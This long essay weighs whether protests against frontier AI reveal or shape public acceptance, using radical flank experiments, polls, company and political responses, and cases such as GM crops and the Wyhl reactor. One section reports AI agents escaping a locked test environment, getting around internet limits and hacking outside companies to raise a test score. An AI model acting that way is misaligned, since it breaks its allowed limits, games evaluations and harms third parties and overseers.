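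In all six experiments, participants who read about extreme actions supported the movement less, and in five they also supported its central cause less. They saw the actions as immoral and felt they had less in common with the people who took them. These effects mostly didn't depend on participants' politics or their prior views on the issue.

If the same is true of AI, Stop AI's blockades probably reduce support for the group, and perhaps for a ban. Hunger strikes are different, because Feinberg and his colleagues defined extreme actions as ones that people see as harmful to others or highly disruptive, and sitting in a chair refusing food doesn't fit that definition.

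A movement's extremists can increase or reduce support for its moderates, which researchers call the radical flank effect. The extremists may make the moderates look reasonable by comparison, or they may discredit everyone in the movement. Brent Simpson, Willer and Feinberg tested this in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (2022), with two online experiments on 2,772 people. Participants read about a moderate animal rights or climate group, and some also read about a more radical group in the same movement.

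In experiments, a moderate group gained support when another group used radical tactics, such as destroying property. Participants also saw the moderate group as less radical in those cases, although its description was the same in every version. A radical agenda alone did not have this effect. Stop AI has both a radical agenda (a permanent ban) and radical tactics (blocking doors), but the experiments suggest that only the tactics would help PauseAI.

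Evidence from a real campaign supports this. In November 2022, the climate group Just Stop Oil disrupted traffic on the M25, London's orbital motorway, for several days. Markus Ostarek and colleagues surveyed the same 1,415 people, a representative sample of the British public, before and after the disruption, and reported the results in *Radical climate protests linked to increases in public support for moderate organizations* (2024). Support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group not involved in the protest, rose from about 50 to about 53 percent. People who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil were more likely to have become supportive of Friends of the Earth.

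That change is small, and the study had no control group of Britons who missed the news, so something else that month could have contributed. The link with awareness makes coincidence less likely but doesn't rule it out, since people who follow climate news closely may differ from others.

*Disruptive climate protests in the UK didn't lead to a loss*, a study by the British research organization Social Change Lab, found no loss of support for climate policies around an earlier wave of Just Stop Oil protests in 2022. The polling company YouGov surveyed about 2,000 people on each of three occasions around the protests. If each survey used a fresh sample, a change of up to about three percentage points could easily be due to chance, so the surveys might have missed a small backlash.

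The results for animal rights protests are less encouraging for activists. Rogers, Özden and colleagues studied Animal Rising, a group that disrupted the Grand National, Britain's biggest horse race, in 2023. They found that the protest made animals a more prominent issue but described the overall results as mixed. Social Change Lab's *How do different protest tactics and messaging strategies affect attitudes towards animals* found that disruptive protest may worsen people's attitudes towards animals in the short term and reduce their willingness to help. The organization's later research suggests that this backlash fades.

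Social Change Lab may not be entirely neutral. Its founder used to work with Extinction Rebellion, and its funders include the Climate Emergency Fund, which supports disruptive climate activism. To its credit, it published the unfavorable animal rights results.

It isn't obvious whether AI is more like climate change or animal rights in this respect. Most Britons had settled views on climate change long before protesters blocked the M25, so an annoying protest was unlikely to alter them. Views on frontier AI are probably less settled, so a blockade might do more harm to its cause than Just Stop Oil did to its own, and a persuasive march might do more good.

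PauseAI can benefit from the contrast with Stop AI only if people can tell the two apart. Participants in Simpson's experiments read separate descriptions of each group, but newspaper readers seldom do. None of the 15 headlines in the table names an organization, and several refer only to an "activist", "protesters" or an unnamed "group". The names are also easy to confuse. At the July march, led by Stop the AI Race, some people carried signs that read "Pause AI". PauseAI US saw a need to distance itself from Stop AI after the lockdown. Clear cases of an outlet naming the wrong group are hard to find, but readers can still confuse the groups if they remember only that "the AI protesters" had a violent member.

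Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, apparently prompted by the Kirchner affair, treated the affair as a warning about the pitfalls of building an activist movement around AI safety. If the public draws the same conclusion, the affair will reduce support for everyone who wants a pause, a negative radical flank effect.

### The missing study of AI protest

No one seems to have published a study of whether an AI protest changed public opinion. *Go mobilize* (2023) noted the lack of significant research on whether AI protests worked, and looked at campaigns against genetically modified crops instead. In *AI in on the march*, Rogers, Ostarek and Nadel (2025) described the AI safety movement as small, concentrated in richer countries, and divided between people who campaign on present harms and those who campaign on the risk of extinction.

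Social Change Lab then sought money for experiments, writing in its Manifund proposal, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, that there was virtually no empirical research on how to mobilize people around AI governance. It planned to test messages about different harms, which is useful but would not test the effect of a march.

The forum essay *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026) describes a trial that Social Change Lab ran in March 2026. The researchers randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to read about different harms from AI, then measured their willingness to act. On an index where environmental harms scored 100, job losses scored 58 and human extinction came last with 14. By the end, more than a quarter of participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* also found extinction to be the least mobilizing message in a test of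 1,063 respondents.

A score of 14 doesn't mean that 14 percent of people would act, or that people dismiss the danger. Someone may believe that AI could kill everyone and still feel that signing a petition would do little. But these results suggest another possible reason for PauseAI's small crowds, which is that the message it chose moves few people to protest. If so, its turnout is weaker evidence of how many people would accept a pause.

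According to the same essay, Hoes and Gilardi found in experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain that talk of extinction raised concern about catastrophe without reducing concern about immediate problems. This is evidence against campaigners' worry that such talk distracts people from present harms. A protest that gets its reasons into the news could plausibly also affect what people worry about, though nobody has measured this.

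### Polls taken after a protest

A poll taken after a protest isn't enough to show whether the protest reflected what the public already thought. Even if a majority in the poll wants a pause, the protest may have persuaded some of them.

Invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose the observer thinks there was a 0.30 probability that a majority wanted a pause at the time of the protest. A year later, a poll finds a majority in favor. If opinion hardly ever changes within a year, she might expect this result with probability 0.9 if the majority already existed and 0.1 if it didn't. The likelihood ratio is 9, and her estimate rises to 0.79. If protests and the news can create a majority within a year, the probability of this result without an existing majority might be 0.4 instead of 0.1. The ratio is then 2.25, and her estimate rises only to 0.49.

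If blockades had instead annoyed people into dropping their support for a pause, a later poll would underestimate how many people had favored one.

If most of the public later stops tolerating frontier AI, then the public has withdrawn its acceptance, even if the protest changed people's minds. The protest's influence casts doubt only on the claim that it was an early sign of opposition that already existed.

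The protests can hardly have caused the results of earlier polls. Pew measured a rise in concern while PauseAI was still drawing a handful of people at a time, and Verasight found broad support for a pause before the hunger strikes and the larger marches. Polls from late 2026 are harder to interpret, because by then respondents had heard about arrests, marches and a jail sentence, as well as warnings from the AI companies.

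The protests are probably still too small to have moved national opinion much. The change in national support is the share of people who notice a protest multiplied by the average change among them. If 5 percent of Americans noticed a march and support for a pause rose by five points among those who did, national support would rise by

0.05 × 5 = 0.25 percentage points

Pollsters would need to question about 300,000 people before the march and another 300,000 afterwards to distinguish that shift from chance. A typical poll questions one or two thousand.

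In *Do Political Protests Matter?* (2013), Andreas Madestam and colleagues used rain to separate the effect of protests from existing opinion. They studied the rallies that the conservative Tea Party movement held across the United States on 15 April 2009. Rain kept people away in some places, while those with dry weather had bigger rallies, and later showed more support for Tea Party positions and cast more Republican votes in the 2010 elections. Because the weather that day had nothing to do with local politics, these differences show that the rallies changed opinion as well as revealing it.

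Irreplaceable's October walkout took place in 50 cities and campuses on a single day, so researchers could compare rainy places with dry ones, as in a study of the Tea Party rallies. Those rallies drew hundreds of thousands of people, though, and a rally of two dozen may be too small to have a detectable effect on polls.

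## How AI companies and politicians responded

A protest too small to shift a national poll might still influence the few people who run AI companies or write laws. Their reactions also help show whether the companies' legitimacy is contested, because it is contested only if someone with standing treats the protesters' objection as one that needs an answer.

The companies have mostly left protesters to their security staff and lawyers.

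| Response | Date | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Silence | September 2025 | Anthropic and Google DeepMind gave the hunger strikers no public answer |
| Security measures | November 2025 | OpenAI told its San Francisco staff to stay inside after an alleged threat |
| Legal action | February 2025 | OpenAI called 911 about a blockade, which led to a conviction in 2026 |
| Legal action | December 2025 | Sam Altman's lawyers persuaded a judge to throw out a subpoena |
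| Public argument | Summer 2025 | DeepMind told reporters it was keeping its safety commitments |
| Possible concession | Late 2025 | DeepMind let British government testers examine a new model before its release |

If a company calls the police because protesters have chained its door, that shows almost nothing about public acceptance, because a popular company would do the same. It would be more informative if an executive argued with the protesters, since he would be conceding that they deserve a reply. However, it is hard to find an executive who has publicly answered a protest group by name.

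### A small request to Google DeepMind

PauseAI UK's 2025 campaign against Google DeepMind tested whether a company would respond better to a much smaller demand than a pause. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, Google and other companies had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which included a promise to explain what part outsiders such as governments play in assessing their models' risks. PauseAI UK accused DeepMind of having broken these commitments when it released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025.

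Protesters staged a mock trial outside DeepMind's London office that June. In August, PauseAI UK published an open letter to Demis Hassabis signed by 63 British politicians, including Des Browne, a former defense secretary, and Beeban Kidron, a member of the House of Lords who campaigns on digital rights. The signatories asked DeepMind to define when it considers a model deployed, publish safety reports on a fixed timetable, and disclose who had tested each model and when, none of which would have required the company to delay training.

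TIME magazine, which broke the story, found that DeepMind had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without first giving access to the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models. A couple of months later, DeepMind gave the institute early access to Gemini 3 Pro. PauseAI UK mentions this in its account of the campaign but does not explicitly take credit for it.

The campaign may well have helped. DeepMind had just been embarrassed in front of 63 politicians over a promise it had already made, and giving the institute early access was an easy way to avoid a repeat. But DeepMind might have given access anyway, and comparing two models can't settle the question. A fixed timetable for safety reports would be better evidence of the campaign's influence, because DeepMind had less reason to adopt one unprompted. It is unclear whether it has adopted one.

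About a week after the letter, Michaël Trazzi began his hunger strike outside DeepMind. He addressed his request to the same man and got no public answer. His request was also modest, but it concerned DeepMind's main business, and no politicians supported him. Members of Parliament can question executives and change the law. If early access was a concession, it was probably made to them, and PauseAI UK's contribution was to recruit them.

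### The industry's turn toward caution

During 2026, several AI companies began to call for something close to what the protesters wanted.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|
| 4 June | Anthropic calls for a way to coordinate a global pause | AI may soon build its own successors |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses break-ins by its AI agents, and Altman later says they forced a pause in training | The break-ins |
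| 28 July | Employees of several companies publish "Pacing the Frontier" | Automated AI research could outrun human control |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces a two-week pause in some training of its latest models | The aftermath of the break-ins |
| 31 August | Anthropic reports pausing its riskier training for several weeks | Break-ins by its own models during tests |
| 12 September | Dario Amodei publishes "We Must Pace the Frontier", and Altman agrees | AI has begun to speed up its own development |
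| By 25 September | OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models | An agent got around limits on its internet access |

The July break-ins did the most to change the mood. OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, escaped a locked test environment and reached the internet. They hacked into at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Altman called the incident the first security breach he had experienced "viscerally". At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three outside organizations during badly configured tests.

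More than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed the open letter "Pacing the Frontier" that month. The signatories want the US government to work with other countries on "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier", but they don't ask anyone to slow down yet. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces the full text.

Some coverage blurred this distinction. *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (6abc, 2026) reported that the staff had urged the government to slow AI development. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) more accurately described a request for the means to slow down if that becomes necessary.

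Company leaders supported the letter along with some of their staff. Amodei signed it, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed it, and Altman said OpenAI had helped with the wording. According to a count relayed by thezvi, 9.8 percent of Anthropic's employees had signed by the evening of its release, along with 3.3 percent of OpenAI's and 1.9 percent of Google DeepMind's. The letter had been public for less than a day, so employees who hadn't signed didn't necessarily disagree with it.

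People who share the protesters' fears disagreed about the letter. thezvi considered it the most important open letter in years and thought stronger wording would have attracted fewer signatures. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that superhuman AI could kill everyone, called it decent by the standards of 2024 but too soft. He argued that if engineers disagreed about whether a bridge had a small or a large chance of collapse, the authorities would close it immediately. He added that the engineers would look foolish if they began a joint statement by praising the commutes the bridge might offer.

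Amodei proposed three steps in his September essay: outside evaluators working inside the companies, coordination within the industry, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first step on its own, and Altman promised that OpenAI would match it. Anthropic has been less willing to act alone on the other two. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi concludes from the company's share prospectus that Anthropic will slow down only if the whole industry does.

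Trazzi's group had asked Anthropic in March for a promise with a similar condition, but Amodei wanted a slower pace, while Trazzi wanted a halt. thezvi also reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic's core plan is recursive self-improvement, and that the company would lose to its rivals without it. Ban RSI wants to prohibit recursive self-improvement.

### Did the protesters cause the change?

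The best evidence of the protesters' influence would be internal documents, such as an email in which executives discussed a march before deciding to pause. It would also help if Altman or an organizer of the employees' letter had publicly named a protest group as a reason for acting. Neither kind of evidence seems to have come to light.

The employees published their letter 17 days after Stop the AI Race marched through San Francisco on 11 July. OpenAI's agents began their attack on Hugging Face on the same day as the march, so the timing alone can't separate the march's influence on the letter from the attack's.

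Break-ins by OpenAI's agents explain the company's pauses better than the protests do. The pauses, in the summer and in late September, each came after its agents had got out of control, and OpenAI gave those incidents as the reason. Marchers had already visited OpenAI and Anthropic in March, and neither company is known to have paused anything then. Executives have a motive to play down protest, because crediting it would encourage more. But a company whose software has just hacked another business faces angry customers, possible lawsuits and official investigations, which is enough to explain a pause without any protests.

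Indirect influence is harder to rule out. Axios notes that AI skeptics, academics and local opponents of data centers campaigned for a slowdown before the companies' own scientists took up the idea, and they may have made it familiar. The protesters may even have influenced the letter's wording by giving its drafters terms to avoid. thezvi praises the letter's use of "pacing" instead of older terms such as "pause" and "shutdown". If activists had made "pause" sound extreme, "pacing" would have looked moderate by comparison, a radical flank effect. This is only a guess, and a drafter who had never heard of PauseAI might also have chosen the gentler word.

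The companies may also have had commercial motives. Some critics of the letter dismissed it as an attempt to protect profits, and an agreed slowdown could benefit companies that are already ahead. Such motives would explain the endorsements better than they would explain the pauses, which delayed the companies.

Jacob Coxon resigned as a researcher at Anthropic in September, accusing AI leaders of "gambling with our lives", and joined the protest outside its headquarters on 19 November, according to KQED. He had already resigned when marchers in San Francisco on 17 September called on AI company staff to quit, so his case does not show that protesters can persuade employees to leave.

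### Public opposition in Anthropic's prospectus

A share prospectus can reveal worries that a company might not otherwise mention, because leaving out a serious risk can expose it to lawsuits. In August, Gizmodo relayed a CNBC report that Anthropic's prospectus would list the public's antipathy toward the company's product and data centers as a "key risk factor". Anthropic made the prospectus public on 26 October 2026.

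Anthropic's prospectus covers public opposition, but mostly to things other than frontier training. Anthropic warns that a serious accident with any company's frontier AI could bring "broad reputational damage to the AI industry, public backlash, and sweeping regulatory responses", according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. This is a warning about a possible future backlash, not an admission that the public has already turned against the company.

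Anthropic's warnings about data centers concern opposition that already exists. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of power, water and climate-related risks*, by Raimonde, quotes a statement that their development "has prompted public controversy and regulatory scrutiny". TNOnline's *Anthropic cita movimento contra centros de dados nos EUA como um problema* adds that Anthropic sees the opposition as increasingly organized across jurisdictions and fears that its fame could draw attention to particular projects. The company is expanding its data centers abroad partly to depend less on the United States.

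Its fear of publicity seems justified. A planned data center in Queensland, Australia, received five objections in the month before its developer named Anthropic as the main tenant on 15 September. By 11 November, 595 of nearly 600 public submissions either opposed the project or asked for a delay, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic’s Australian data centre overwhelmingly opposed by residents*. The later objectors may have been reacting to the publicity rather than to Anthropic, and people who write to a planning authority rarely represent residents as a whole.

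The prospectus also mentions "political backlash". Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety*, explains that this warning concerns reactions to the company's stance on safety. It does not refer to public opposition to AI. Anthropic's stance has already led to one expensive reaction. In February 2026, Trump said he had ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's technology after it refused to permit some military and surveillance uses, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. The government wanted fewer restrictions on AI in that dispute, whereas the protesters want many more.

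The passages these outlets quote do not mention marches, hunger strikes or demands for a pause. But Anthropic accepts the protesters' main premise, since it tells investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that some people at the company share this concern.

These warnings deserve only moderate weight. Risk factors fill 93 of the prospectus's 335 pages, but in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, Jay Ritter, an expert on stock market debuts, notes that companies commonly disclose many risks before selling shares. A company can list a risk without expecting it to happen. Anthropic's decision to build more data centers abroad is better evidence that it takes local opposition seriously, because it involves money.

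### Hearings, speeches and refusals

Politicians have been more willing than executives to meet the protest groups. In February 2026, PauseAI held a public conference in the European Parliament after two days of training for its organizers. Brando Benifei, who helped lead the Parliament's work on the EU's AI Act, spoke about the law's strengths and limits. He argued that the act's code of practice could also cover models companies use only internally. This would matter to the protesters because a company could otherwise build a dangerous system and use it for research without ever releasing it. Several attendees have since met their own representatives. But speaking at a conference is a small commitment for a politician, and Benifei was not endorsing a pause.

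PauseAI UK has had somewhat more success in London. It proposed a debate on AI safety, which took place in December 2025 in Westminster Hall, the House of Commons' second debating chamber. The group sent a memo to every member of Parliament and drafted parts of some speeches. Its director, Miller, believes three members, Ben Lake, Iqbal Mohamed and Shockat Adam, used its notes. Mohamed later proposed one of the group's amendments to a cybersecurity bill.

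That is real access, but to few people. When PauseAI UK showed Trazzi's documentary about California's SB 1047 in Parliament in October 2025, two MPs, one member of the House of Lords and four or five staffers came. A group that never marched could also have sent memos and shown films, so these results are better evidence of competent lobbying than of effective protest. It is hard to find a bill or legislative speech that cites the marches as a reason to act.

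Protesters marched to San Francisco's City Hall on 17 September 2026 to ask the city to declare an emergency over AI. Africanews reported no reply from Mayor Daniel Lurie or the Board of Supervisors. Even a sympathetic mayor might have hesitated, since a city can't stop a company from training a model in another state. Wynd Kaufmyn of Stop AI told Gazetteer SF that she especially hoped to persuade the board's president, Rafael Mandelman, an old acquaintance.

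Trump has refused to slow AI. The Associated Press reported that in late September he vowed never to "stifle" it, a few days after saying the United States was not going to put on the brakes. The same day he made that vow, he signed a voluntary accord with six technology companies on internal controls and outside auditors. By then Amodei and Altman had both called for a slower pace. Since the president turned down the heads of two of the most valuable AI companies, his indifference to a few hundred marchers is very weak evidence that the public doesn't support them.

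Other politicians have responded quickly to opposition that could cost them their seats. Engadget's *Anthropic's political problem will get worse before it gets better* reports that by August 2026, candidates from both parties had spent more than $35 million on advertisements against data centers. That month, the committee that works to elect Republican senators warned in a private memo that data centers were "the anchor hanging around Husted's neck", referring to Senator Jon Husted of Ohio. There seems to be no similar memo about a candidate's position on pausing AI.

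### Weak support or low costs

Skeptics can argue that companies ignore the protesters because few people support them. If millions of customers and voters were ready to follow PauseAI, a sensible chief executive would have met its leaders long ago. The protesters can answer that companies respond to lost acceptance only when it harms them, and a march past an office does almost no harm. On this view, companies could spend years ignoring even a cause that most people support.

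About two-thirds of Americans told pollsters in 2025 that they supported some kind of pause, at least when they were offered no alternative. AI companies ignored this and kept training larger models until their own agents broke into other people's systems. The companies have taken opposition more seriously where it could delay construction. In November 2026, voters favored restrictions on data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot contests, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. In Australia, the developer Goodman Group had already scrapped a data center worth about A$1.2 billion after a public backlash.

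An opponent can harm a company without public support. The Pentagon did Anthropic more damage than any protest group has, and did so without consulting the public. A company's response to an opponent is therefore better evidence of the opponent's power than of its popularity, as Boutilier's argument about social licenses would predict.

The protesters' answer has its own weakness, because if silence is compatible with lost acceptance and a concession confirms it, no company response could count against them. To avoid this, they would have to say in advance how they expect an angry public to retaliate, such as by canceling subscriptions or withholding votes over frontier training. Voters have retaliated over data centers, but there is little sign that customers have done so over more powerful models. OpenAI still counted 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, two months after its agents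 broke into Hugging Face.

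## What protests over data centers and earlier technologies foretold

Companies have misjudged the public before, though the AI companies may be right that they can ignore the protesters. Older disputes over technology have clearer outcomes, so an early protest can be classed as a hit if the people affected later stopped accepting the technology, or as a false alarm if they kept tolerating it. Protests over genetically modified (GM) crops and a German nuclear reactor look like hits, while those over a particle collider and 5G phone masts look like false alarms.

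### Genetically modified crops in Britain

Early on 26 July 1999, about 30 Greenpeace activists used bolt cutters to get into a field of GM maize near Lyng, in Norfolk. They wore white decontamination suits and cut the crop with a tractor-towed mower until the police arrested them. Their leader, Lord Melchett, had already told the farmer in a letter that 73 percent of the public opposed GM (O'Brien, 2021, *We stand in the Luddite legacy*).

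The maize was part of a government program to test the effects on wildlife of the weedkillers that GM crops can withstand. The program had 258 sites in England between 2000 and 2002, so activists in much of the country had a target nearby. Most British activists who destroyed crops did so covertly, according to *Tactics, traditions, and opportunities*, a comparison of British and French campaigns. This makes their numbers hard to estimate, since a few people could have carried out many attacks.

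The polling company MORI had been asking Britons about GM food since 1996. The table combines results from its *GM Food Opposition Continues* and *GM Food*.

| Date | Support | Neither | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 1996 | 31% | 16% | 50% |
| June 1998 | 22% | 15% | 58% |
| February 2003 | 14% | 25% | 56% |
| June 2003 | 14% | 33% | 46% |
| July–September 2003 | 13% | 39% | 36% |

Half the public opposed GM food more than two years before the raid at Lyng. Anyone who read the polls could have known this, so the raid did not reveal a hidden majority. MORI ran the first poll for Greenpeace and the second for GeneWatch, another critic of GM, and the wording changed slightly after 1998. Melchett's 73 percent was well above MORI's figures, so it may have come from a different question.

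Britons had particular reasons to be suspicious of GM food. In the mid-1990s, the crisis over "mad cow" disease badly damaged their trust in official assurances about food. American GM soya then turned up in most processed foods, at first without a label.

In September 2000, a jury in Norwich acquitted 28 of the activists of criminal damage. English law lets people damage property to protect other property, and the jury accepted that the activists had cut the maize to keep its pollen from contaminating nearby crops, according to The Independent's *Greenpeace GM crop attack declared legal*. Their defense was more concrete than Wynd Kaufmyn's in San Francisco, since pollen can reach a neighboring farm within days.

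The acquittal is some evidence that ordinary people sympathized with the activists, but an earlier jury had failed to agree on the same charge. English judges can accept a verdict from ten of twelve jurors, so at least three jurors probably took each side. The acquittal also changed less than the newspaper's headline implied. A lawyer quoted in FWi's *GM acquittal ‘sets no precedent’* (2000) pointed out that another jury could decide the opposite, and the government said the crop trials would continue.

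Supermarkets did the industry more damage than the jury did. In 1996, two chains introduced a cheap, clearly labelled GM tomato paste, which sold well at first. In 1998, the frozen-food chain Iceland promised to remove GM ingredients from its own products. Other chains followed, and the paste disappeared from the shelves in 1999. Its early sales had not shown that shoppers were committed to GM food, because they could easily switch to ordinary paste. Supermarkets also lost very little by dropping the GM one.

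Schurman (2004) argues in *Fighting "Frankenfoods"* that the industry's structure was a primary reason the movement against genetically modified food succeeded in Western Europe. Activists didn't have to persuade the seed companies, because supermarkets stood between those companies and the public and had their own reputations to protect.

### The GM Nation debate

In the summer of 2003, the British government held a public debate called GM Nation to find out what people thought about growing GM crops commercially. Organizers estimated that 20,000 people attended its meetings, and the debate received more than 36,500 feedback forms. The response was far larger than any AI protest has had, but the participants had chosen to take part.

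The organizers anticipated this problem and recruited 77 people from a broad cross-section of the public, leaving out anyone already involved in the issue, as The Open University explains. They met in ten groups, spent two weeks looking into GM on their own and then met again. Separately, the official evaluators commissioned MORI to survey a representative sample of 1,363 people soon after the debate ended.

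*Difficulties in evaluating public engagement initiatives*, by the evaluators Rowe, Horlick-Jones and colleagues (2005), found that the participants were more negative about GM food than the public. The official results, which a campaign group reproduced in GMWatch's *Most Britons 'oppose GM crops'/Read the report* (2003), show the size of the gap. Of the people who filled in the forms, 54 percent never wanted GM crops grown in Britain, and 86 percent were unhappy with the idea of eating GM food. In MORI's survey, 36 percent opposed GM food and 39 percent neither supported nor opposed it.

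The two groups mostly agreed about the risks. Among those who filled in forms, 93 percent thought not enough was known about the long-term health effects, as did 85 percent of MORI's sample. They disagreed much more about the benefits. Only 13 percent of those who filled in forms agreed that GM crops could help developing countries, compared with 56 percent of MORI's sample. The participants' views therefore reflected the public's worries fairly well but greatly understated its hopes.

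About 69 percent of the people who returned forms had never been to a meeting about GM before the debate, and their answers did not differ significantly from those of people who had. Newcomers to a cause are usually better evidence of public opinion than veterans, but these newcomers were little help because they too had chosen to take part.

The industry's spokesman, Paul Rylott, said that "public meetings do not equal public opinion". He was right, and *Using surveys in public participation processes for risk decision-making* (Pidgeon, Poortinga and colleagues, 2005) reached a similar conclusion from the survey, describing public opinion as fragmented, with a lot of ambivalence alongside outright opposition.

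The recruited groups began with little knowledge of GM and became more worried as they learned more, though they stayed more open to its possible benefits than committed opponents did. So the activists overstated how hostile people were but may have been right about which way opinion would move if people paid attention. The groups included only 77 people, too few to establish this, and groups that discuss a worry often become more worried whatever the facts are.

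According to Rowe and colleagues, the debate had only a minor influence on policy. In March 2004 the government approved one variety of GM maize under strict conditions. Within weeks its maker, Bayer, gave up on it, saying the conditions made it uneconomic. Commercial GM farming in Britain never started.

The protests succeeded if judged by what happened to the crops, but their success with public opinion was less clear. In MORI's last survey, only 40 percent called GM food unacceptable, 27 percent called it acceptable, and most of the rest had no firm view. The supermarkets hadn't needed a majority to object, since a chain has good reason to drop a product if even a tenth of its customers might shop elsewhere because of it.

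### The reactor at Wyhl

The authorities chose Wyhl, a village of about 3,000 people near the Rhine in southwestern Germany, as the site of what would have been the world's largest nuclear power station, according to *Environmentalists Protest the Construction of a Nuclear Power Plant in Wyhl (1975)* (Mossmann, 1975). Local winegrowers feared for their livelihoods. After the builders got a partial license in early 1975, some 3,000 people met in a neighboring village, and four municipalities decided to go to court.

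On the morning of 18 February 1975, about 300 local people walked onto the building site. Most were middle-aged farmers and winegrowers, according to the Environment & Society Portal, and within an hour they had stopped every machine. Police cleared the site two days later. The following weekend, 20,000 to 30,000 people demonstrated there, by the Global Nonviolent Action Database's estimate, and protesters occupied the site again, this time for months.

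The first occupation involved only 300 people, but that equaled a tenth of the village's population. A march by the same proportion of San Francisco's residents would have about 80,000 people. The occupiers were also unlikely protesters, which made them better evidence of wider discontent than 300 students from Berlin would have been.

Even so, the village was divided, and 55 percent of voters in a local vote that January had agreed to sell the land for the power station. Much of the opposition came from the surrounding towns and from across the French border, where people would have shared the risk without receiving any of the money. Whether the reactor had local acceptance therefore depended on whether "local" meant the village or the region.

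*Between Grassroots Protest and Green Politics*, a history of the movement, argues that the coalition also broadened because people came to see official misconduct as a threat to democracy, as well as the threat to their vines. A winegrower and a city dweller who disagreed about reactors could both object to how the state was treating the region.

A court withdrew the building permit in 1977. A higher court sided with the builders in 1982, but the state government shelved the project the next year, and the reactor was never built. The objectors could stop it in two ways, by suing over the permit and by physically blocking construction at the site.

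The Wyhl protests correctly foretold that the region would reject nuclear power, but whether they foretold the same for the country is harder to judge. West Germany kept opening new reactors until 1989, and Germany closed its last three only in 2023, almost fifty years after the protests in 1975. The disasters at Chernobyl and Fukushima, which nobody at Wyhl could have foreseen, contributed to that outcome.

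Protesters were less successful at Fessenheim, a short way up the Rhine in France. More than a thousand people marched there in 1971 against a planned nuclear power station, but it opened in 1977 and ran until 2020. The technology was the same, and many of the protesters on the two banks knew one another, but the French state gave objectors far fewer chances to block a reactor.

### A particle collider and phone masts

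The Large Hadron Collider is a ring-shaped machine near Geneva that smashes particles together at very high energies. Before it started up in 2008, a few people warned that it might create a tiny black hole or a strange form of matter that would destroy the Earth. Two of them, Walter Wagner and Luis Sancho, sued in Hawaii to delay it, but a judge dismissed the case for lack of jurisdiction. Other objectors asked the European Court of Human Rights for an emergency order but did not get one.

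The collider case is the closest of the older cases to the argument about extinction from AI. A small group of experts was running an experiment that critics said could kill everyone, and nobody had asked everyone's permission. But the collider's physicists had a very good answer, because cosmic rays hit the Earth with even more energy all the time and the Earth is still here. AI companies have no similar natural experiment to point to, and some of their own leaders say the danger is real.

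The Large Hadron Collider's opponents never attracted a mass following, and physicists used the machine to find the Higgs boson in 2012. The opposition counts as a false alarm, although good polls on whether the public accepted the risk are hard to find. Most people may have assumed that the physicists knew what they were doing. The opponents also had no leverage, because the collider had no customers who could leave and the courts they approached would not stop it.

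The campaign against 5G, the fifth generation of mobile networks, was much larger. Thousands of people demonstrated in the Swiss capital, Bern, in September 2019, and several Swiss cantons delayed new masts. In the spring of 2020, arsonists attacked dozens of masts in Britain. Many of the arsonists apparently believed a false rumor that 5G caused Covid-19. Yet the world had more than two billion 5G subscriptions by the end of 2024.

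Concern about phones was widespread. MORI's 2003 survey asked people to rate their concern about several risks from 0 to 4. For radiation from mobile phone handsets, 52 percent chose 3 or 4, and for GM food 51 percent did. Although the public was about equally worried about both, people kept buying phones and largely did without GM food.

The most likely reason is that a phone was very useful and had no close substitute without radiation, while GM tomato paste tasted like any other. A chatbot is more like a phone in this respect. People may therefore tolerate a technology that worries them, so levels of concern in a poll are a poor guide to what they will give up.

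Opponents of 5G had a formal way to object, because a company usually needs approval to put up a large new mast. But English planning policy tells councils not to set their own health standards for masts that meet international limits on radiation. A council could therefore reject such a mast for its appearance, but not because residents feared it would harm their health.

### Data centers in Washington State

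On 4 October 2026, activists held 19 events across Washington State to demand a statewide halt to new data centers, the large buildings full of computers that run AI systems. Common Dreams reported that the events drew "hundreds" of people in total. The largest was a march of 150 people in Spokane, and around 60 rallied in Walla Walla. These crowds were no bigger than those outside the AI companies' offices, but their campaign had already won something the other protesters had not.

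In April, news broke that four companies wanted to build five large data centers in Seattle. At full capacity, the data centers would have used about a third as much electricity as the whole city does on an average day. In June, the city council voted 9–0 to stop permitting large new data centers for a year, with an option to extend the halt by six months. More than 70 other American cities and counties already had temporary or permanent bans, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Seattle passes moratorium on new data centers amid national backlash*. Spokane and Pierce County, which includes Tacoma, followed.

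Common Dreams' *'We're Not a Company Town'* reports that over 98,000 residents wrote to the council and the mayor. If that is right, about one in eight people in Seattle sent a letter. But the figure may count letters rather than people, and form letters take seconds to send. At the council meeting, 52 people spoke in favor of the halt and nobody spoke against it. The speakers were not a representative sample of the city, just as people at the GM Nation meetings were not representative of Britain, and the industry had already made its case to council members in private.

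The Annenberg survey and the November ballot results are better evidence, and both went against data centers. Activists and the public largely agreed on this issue, so the small protests were an accurate sign of wider opposition, at least where a data center was planned nearby.

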